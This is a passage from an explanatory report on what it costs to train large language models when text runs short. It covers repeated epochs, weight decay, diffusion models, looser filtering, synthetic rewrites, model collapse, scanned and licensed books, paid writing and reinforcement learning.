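| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |

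With the usual weight decay, the last doubling of compute made the model slightly worse, but with strong weight decay it clearly improved the model on the same training text. Strong weight decay cut the penalty constant P by about 70%. However, it gives a higher loss at every compute budget when training makes a single pass over new text, so a developer gains from it only once text is scarce enough to need heavy repetition.

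Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their bound applies to a method that overfits easily. They got a similar improvement by having the tokenizer split the same sentence differently on each pass, so that the model wasn't trained on identical token sequences. In their tests, this made the model worse at up to 4 epochs but reduced the rise in loss between 4 and 16 epochs from 0.218 to 0.054 bits per byte.

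In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used strong weight decay and also trained the model to predict the next tokens from a copy of each batch with some tokens randomly hidden. With 100 million unique tokens, adding this second task lowered the loss of their largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but the model has to process each batch twice.

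Random hiding also explains part of the interest in diffusion language models. A diffusion model fills in hidden tokens from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token, and the training program hides different tokens on every pass. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to diffusion models and got an R* of about 500 instead of 15. Repeated text remained almost as good as new text for up to 100 epochs.

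With R* at 500, one more fresh-equivalent token after 99 extra epochs would take only about 1.2 times as much compute as a fresh one. But diffusion models may need much more compute from the start. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these models needed up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss with a single pass.

The reported advantage of diffusion models probably comes mostly from weak regularization of the ordinary models. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which makes the two about equal because a diffusion model's loss is an upper estimate. The value of 15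 for R* therefore depends on how the developer trains the model and is not a fixed property of text.

More text still lowers the loss under every method in these studies. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and extrapolated to larger amounts. The part of the loss that more text can remove fell by about 15% each time the text doubled, whether they used the usual method, strong weight decay or ensembles. A better method lowers the loss as much as multiplying the developer's text by a certain factor would, but the amount of text then limits the developer again at that lower loss.

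If their estimated 5.17-fold saving held for the largest runs, it would be worth a little under two years of dataset growth at 2.4 times a year. The 1.3-fold gain from hidden tokens would be worth less than four months.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

All this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Unique text |
|---|---|---|
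| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 44 billion tokens in the four-epoch run |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 2.5 billion | 25 to 100 million |
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | 1 billion for the largest model |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 100 to 400 million |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion in the main experiments | 50 million to 6 billion |
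| Wang and Kanamori | 520 million | 100 million in the repeated pool |

A developer with 60 trillion unique tokens would have over 1,000 times as much text as the four-epoch run and 300,000 times as much as Kim and colleagues used in most of their tests. Formulas that agree fairly well on small models produce opposite results when extrapolated that far.

Training a model with 15 trillion parameters on four passes through 75 trillion tokens is nearly as good as training it on a single pass through 300 trillion new tokens, according to the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. For the same run, the formula of Chai and Xiong gives an extra loss of about 0.012 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 nats per token at 4 bytes a token. That is more than the whole data term for a run on 300 trillion new tokens, which is 0.011 with the refitted Chinchilla constants. Taken literally, the newer formula therefore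 makes four passes through the same text worse than one.

The result for the largest model tested suggests that this is too pessimistic. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, also for four passes, and its loss was 0.5% higher than with new text. For a loss between 2 and 3, that is an increase of 0.010 to 0.015, less than half of what the newer formula gives. Weight decay, which they used at the standard setting, may explain some of the difference.

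Chai and Xiong saw a similar decline in one of their own tests, where half of each run came from a subset of web text repeated eight times. The extra loss was about a third smaller for a model with 1.2 billion parameters than for one with 45 million. At the limit, though, even a very small penalty could cancel the gain from repetition, because by the refitted constants, four times as much new text would lower the loss of the 15-trillion-parameter model by only 0.007.

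## What does it cost to get more text or a substitute for it?

Once further passes over the same text stop helping, a developer needs text the run hasn't used, or a substitute for it. The options include web pages that filters threw out, rewrites by another model, second-hand books, licensed archives and new writing by paid authors. The most expensive option costs several hundred thousand times as much per token as the cheapest.

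### What it costs to train on a token

The developer has to pay for computation as well as text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) cites estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Each took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a cost of $50 million would mean a price of roughly $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Small buyers pay more. The Tamil project with $4,000 for pre-training expected to pay $5 to $6 for the same amount.

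At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, training on a million tokens costs

6 × N × 10⁶ / 10¹⁸ dollars.

Training on a million tokens costs $0.42 for a model with 70 billion parameters and $90 for one with 15 trillion, the compute-optimal size for 300 trillion tokens. Training the larger model on all 300 trillion would cost $27 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, and four more years at that rate would cut these costs to about a fifth.

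Suppose a developer can buy text for $100 per million tokens. The text would cost over 200 times as much as the computation for the smaller model, but about the same as the computation for the larger one. A source that is far too expensive for a small model can therefore make sense for a very large one.

### Looser filters

The cheapest extra text is text the developer has already crawled and discarded. It costs nothing to buy, but training on it takes as much computation per token as training on a good textbook, so its value depends on how much a model learns from it.

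Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, found that such text brought no benefit. They started with 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed ordinary filters. They used a separate language model to rank the passages by perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, and then trained models with 124 million parameters on different slices of the ranking. Keeping only the middle half lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with keeping everything, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%.

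Every run processed about 33 billion tokens, so the model trained on the middle 30% of the text made more than 14 passes over it, while the model trained on all the text made 4.4. Even so, the model trained on all the text performed slightly worse.

Villalobos and colleagues used this experiment to set the low end of their range for usable web text at 10%. They assumed that ordinary filters had first cut the crawl to 20% of its size. But Marion and colleagues describe the 20% as a random sample that they drew to save computation, so the 10% doesn't follow from their results. The estimate may still be about right, because the filters behind the RefinedWeb dataset keep a similar share of a raw crawl.

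In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that, given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on unfiltered text, while the smallest models did better on filtered text. They compared 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions of it, training models of several sizes on each for many different lengths of time. The RefinedWeb filters kept 13% of the text, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline filters kept 2.1%.

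Even documents with their words in random order helped the larger models. In a scrambled sentence about the capital of France, "France" and "Paris" still appear close together, and a large enough model can learn something from that.

Differences in model size and number of passes may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Marion's main models had 124 million parameters, fewer than the size at which unfiltered text began to give better results. Pruning also helped her group's 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that model made only one pass over 7.6 billion tokens. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about ten passes over a 10-billion-token crawl before the unfiltered text gave better results than the RefinedWeb version.

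The training needed grows quickly with the size of the crawl. The same model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens and three over 2 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that training without a filter would start to beat training with one at around 10³⁰ FLOP. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, that run would cost $1 trillion. The text would be free, but the run would take 37 times as much compute as the compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens.

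A developer can also loosen a filter without removing it, which helps at much lower compute than removing it does. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share to keep at 10²³ FLOP is the top 10% of one filtered web dataset and the top 30% of another. The first share grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.14. It would reach about 57% for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, though this extrapolates the fit by more than five orders of magnitude. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when good text was scarce, a looser filter consistently beat repeating the best slice, but this advantage disappeared as the supply of text grew.

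### Rewriting text with a model

A developer can also ask a language model to rewrite a web page as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and then train on the new version alongside the original. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, worked out what this costs. The rewriting model takes about 2 operations per parameter to read each token and another 2 to write one. With Nᵣ parameters in the rewriter and a fraction R of rewritten text, the total compute is

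C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD.

At the same price as before, a million rewritten tokens cost $0.007 to produce with a model of 1.7 billion parameters and $0.28 with one of 70 billion. If the rewriting model is as large as the model being trained, each rewritten token takes two thirds more compute than an ordinary one.

A rewrite can put a fact in different words, spell out a missing step or arrange scattered details in a table. It can also introduce mistakes. It can't add a true fact that neither the page nor the rewriter's own training supplied, except by luck. The formula of Roberts and colleagues estimates the overall effect on loss:

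L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T).

T is the amount of human text available. The constant E becomes E(R), which depends on the share of rewrites because rewritten text differs from the text used to test the model. F is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from the one Lovelace and colleagues proposed. For example, a run that processes 30 billion tokens but has only 5 billion tokens of human text must go through that text six times. If half the run is rewrites, it needs only three passes and the penalty is smaller.

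Roberts and colleagues first tested a case where human text was plentiful, combining FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with rewrites of its pages by SmolLM2, a small open model. They fitted the formula to runs that used little compute and predicted the best share of rewrites for larger runs. That share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They then trained four models at 10²² FLOP, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites. The model with 32% had the lowest loss, 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the model trained on human text alone.

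The change in loss varied widely between kinds of text. A third of the average improvement came from computer code, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On Wikipedia it fell from 0.726 to 0.716, and on two samples of ordinary web text it rose slightly. SmolLM2's developers had trained it on specialised collections of code and mathematics, which FineWeb-Edu lacks. The rewrites therefore passed on some of what SmolLM2 had learned from other sources. A developer who has already put all usable human text into one run would have no such outside source.

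The second experiment comes closer to that developer's position. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through that text. They then trained it to follow instructions, using 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, so the rewriter had little information from outside the corpus.

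At every model size, the best mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best run on human text alone. With human text alone, the loss began to rise once a run had more compute than three passes over the text require. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the three-pass budget to 71% at eight times that budget. On question-answering tests, though, human text alone was better up to a budget of six passes.

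These budgets don't include the compute used to train the rewriter, which was equivalent to one more pass. Including it would increase the smallest budgets by a third but the largest by only 4%. The gain was also smaller when the human text came from another dataset, DCLM. The experiment used 5 billion tokens, whereas a developer running out of public text would have at least 50 trillion.

Rewriting thus seems to let a developer get more out of the same text for about the price of the computation, but the gains shrink as the share of rewrites grows. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of human text with rephrased web text or machine-written textbooks. According to Roberts and colleagues' summary, the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and rephrased text alone did worse than human text. They also cite experiments by Qin and colleagues in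 which the benefit of machine-written mathematics levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. Beyond that point, more text would cost just as much per token to produce and add almost no benefit.

The AI Index's assessment is more sceptical. Data Stewards (2026) summarises it as finding that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training but doesn't produce better models than high-quality real text. This is compatible with the second experiment, which compared rewrites with more passes over the same text. Roberts and colleagues didn't show that 5 billion tokens and their rewrites are as good as 50 billion tokens of new human writing.

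### Model collapse

Machine-written text is plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues note that OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The usual objection to training on such text is model collapse, in which each generation of models is trained on the previous one's output and the text becomes less varied and less accurate.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose a name appears once in a million sentences, and a developer trains the next model on a million sentences written by the current one. The chance that the name doesn't appear at all is

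(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

If a rare name is missing from model-generated text, a model trained only on that text can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on that model's output. Over many generations, more and more rare names, words and facts disappear.

The best-known demonstration appeared in Nature in 2024. According to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a small model from Meta on its own output and tested it with a passage about medieval church towers. The first generation still wrote about architecture, but by the ninth the model was listing species of rabbit that don't exist.

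This is a mathematical necessity, as TMTPost calls it, only when machine text replaces human text in each generation. If the developer keeps the human text and adds machine text to it, the rare name stays in the dataset. TMTPost also reports research in which performance didn't fall sharply when real data remained in the mix. Roberts and colleagues kept the human text and made only one generation of rewrites.

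Checking the output also helps. A program can test whether code runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right, and the developer can discard the failures. Training on the answers that pass gives the model new information about which of its attempts were correct. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems only from synthetic data. They are less sure that this would work for ordinary prose, which is harder to check.

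Mixing and checking can prevent collapse, but they don't make a machine-written page as useful as a human-written one. TMTPost reports that, by the AI Index's count, just over half of newly published web content has been machine-written since early 2025. Books printed before 2022 are free of such text, which is one reason people trade in used copies.

### Books, bought and licensed

In early 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began buying printed books in bulk. According to the court's order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a lawsuit by authors, it bought millions of books for "many millions of dollars", and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars within about a year.

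Tens of millions of dollars for millions of books suggests a price of about $10 a book, though anything from a few dollars to $50 would fit. Friedman, a publishing journalist, says the number of books was possibly 1 million, which would suggest a price towards the higher end of that range. A book of 80,000 words has about 100,000 tokens, so $10 a book is $100 per million tokens. Scanning may cost extra.

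Books are a small source compared with the web. A million books contain about 0.1 trillion tokens, and the book database ISBNdb lists more than 111 million, according to TMTPost. If each had a different text of average length, they would contain about 11 trillion tokens and cost $1.1 billion at $10 a copy. The true token count is smaller because many entries are new editions of the same work. Even 11 trillion tokens, added to 60 trillion usable tokens from the web, would cover only about ten weeks of growth in training data at the past rate of 2.4 times a year.

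The last books would also cost much more than the first. Cutting off a book's spine to scan it is quick and cheap, but it destroys the copy. DesignRush reports that Elon Musk has asked his AI team to scan rare books without cutting them, which takes longer. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it buys books through ordinary commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare books.

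Amazon, like Anthropic, buys books for AI training. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* followed a tracking device hidden in a book to an Amazon site in Las Vegas, where the company scans and destroys books. Evidence about the middlemen is weaker. ISBNdb advertised orders of up to a million books for AI developers, but after the press coverage it told 404 Media that the offer was a test of market interest and that it had never bought or scanned a book for training.

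One American court ruling allows this kind of scanning. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought because each digital copy replaced a printed one. He ruled against Anthropic over millions of books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works.

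Anthropic's settlement of $3,000 a book works out to $30,000 per million tokens, assuming 100,000 tokens a book. The payment settled a claim over pirated copies, although a post quoted by DesignRush calls it "the price of the data wall". A ruling in the same case let Anthropic scan a legally bought copy for a few dollars. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) points out that $3,000 was far below the maximum penalty of $150,000 a book.

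Licensing is another option, but few prices are public. According to TMTPost, Oli Huggins of the publisher Packt told reporters that AI companies offer about $10 a book for a permanent licence, which he called economically unattractive. That also works out at about $100 per million tokens. This is one publisher's account of offers, so accepted prices may be much higher.

This price may be similar to that of a used book because a developer who can legally scan a $10 copy has little reason to pay a publisher much more. Anthropic had been discussing licences with publishers but, according to the court's order, let those talks lapse and contacted book distributors instead. Owners of unprinted archives are in a stronger position because developers can't buy a second-hand copy of a private database.

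### Paying people to write

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 million people writing full time could produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They assume 40 words a minute for 8 hours a day:

10,000,000 × 40 × 60 × 8 × 365 ≈ 70 trillion words.

This total assumes that everyone works every day of the year. With 250 working days, it falls to 48 trillion words. At 0.8 words per token, the two totals are 88 trillion and 60 trillion tokens.

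Each person types 2,400 words an hour, or 3,000 tokens, so a million tokens takes 333 hours. If wages for the full 365 days came to $300 billion, they would average a little over $10 an hour, and the text would cost about $3,400 per million tokens.

The estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars is probably too low for text worth training on, because it assumes forty words a minute, which is closer to typing speed than to the pace of writing good prose. A writer who earned $30 an hour and wrote 500 words in that time would cost $48,000 per million tokens. Villalobos and colleagues already doubt that paying for general text would be economical, though they think commissioned writing could be valuable in small amounts for certain kinds of data.

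*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates that paying people fairly for the text used to train 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. Most developers paid nothing for that text.

### What an improvement costs

The next table compares these sources. As a reference point, training on a million tokens costs $0.42 for a model with 70 billion parameters and $90 for one with 15 trillion.

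| Source | Price per million tokens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded web pages | almost nothing | Low value per token, especially for small models |
| Rewrites by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | $0.007 | Falling value as their share grows |
| Rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter model | $0.28 | The same |
| Used books at $10 each | about $100 | At most about 11 trillion tokens |
| Licensed books at $10 each | about $100 | Owners' willingness to sell |
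| Commissioned writing at $10 an hour | about $3,400 | Wages and the number of writers |

Text that is cheap per token may not be a cheap way to improve a model. The refitted Chinchilla constants let us estimate the cost of lowering the loss by 0.001 for a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens. The estimate includes the computation needed to train on any new text.

| Purchase | Total reduction in loss | Average cost per 0.001 |
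|---|---|---|
| Every book in the catalogue | 0.00014 | $15 billion |
| A larger model, up to 10 times the compute | 0.0069 | $35 billion |
| A year's writing by 10 million people | 0.0009 | $330 billion |
| A larger model, from 10 to 100 times the compute | 0.0031 | $780 billion |

By this estimate, a developer would buy the books first, then enlarge the model, and hire 10 million writers only when enlarging the model further became very expensive. Training on the new text several times would lower the loss two to three times as much as training on it once, but would require more compute. Cheaper chips would make larger models more attractive relative to hiring writers, because wages wouldn't fall with the price of chips.

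The formula treats all text as equally informative, so it can't measure the value of filling a particular gap. A few thousand expert answers on a neglected subject might barely change the average loss and still matter a lot to someone who asks about that subject.

### Reinforcement learning

A developer can also spend the money on reinforcement learning, which needs little new text. The model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the more successful attempts more likely in future. For tasks in mathematics or programming, a program can check each attempt.

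The model generates most of the tokens itself as it attempts problems. A million problems of 200 words each would contain 250 million tokens, less than 0.002% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. The main costs are the computation for all the attempts and writing the problems and reliable checks.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how this can change a developer's choices. Researchers at Epoch estimated in September 2025 that it had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. They argued that OpenAI could get more improvement for its money by extending the later stages of training on a smaller model than by pre-training a larger one. Extending those stages on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer. They expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again.

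Capabilities have kept rising since. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's latest figures, from 2026, show that pace continuing. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year.

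This is evidence that models can improve in other ways, but not that public text is plentiful. A developer would choose reinforcement learning if it gave more improvement per dollar, whether or not the developer was short of text. These models are also pre-trained on human text first. And many tasks, such as writing a good biography, have no answer that a program can check.

### Text that no price will buy

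Some text can't be bought at any price. A messaging company may be unable to release its users' conversations without breaking privacy law, and an owner may refuse every offer. A rising marginal cost doesn't describe these texts, because it implies that another unit is always for sale at a higher price.

For a large general-purpose model, the refusal usually matters little, because the developer can also lower the loss with other text, rewrites or a larger model. If it loses one archive, it pays more for the same improvement. In the Anthropic case, for example, the company could still buy the same books in print after the ruling against pirated copies.

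If the archive holds the only record of a subject, there may be no substitute for it. A developer of medical software can't get the details of real patients' illnesses by rewriting textbooks. Data Stewards argues that limited access to real-world clinical data already produces systems that generalise poorly and miss important unusual cases. A language that people mostly use in private messages presents a similar problem. "Rising marginal cost" is the wrong description for these subjects because a larger budget wouldn't provide the missing information.

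Cost can also stop a developer from adding text when more is still available. Suppose a company expects a 0.001 reduction in loss to bring in $50 billion. By the estimates above, it would buy the books and enlarge its model, at least for part of the first tenfold increase in compute. It wouldn't hire the 10 million writers, who would cost $330 billion for the same reduction. Its dataset would then stop growing unless the writing became cheaper or the improvement became worth more.
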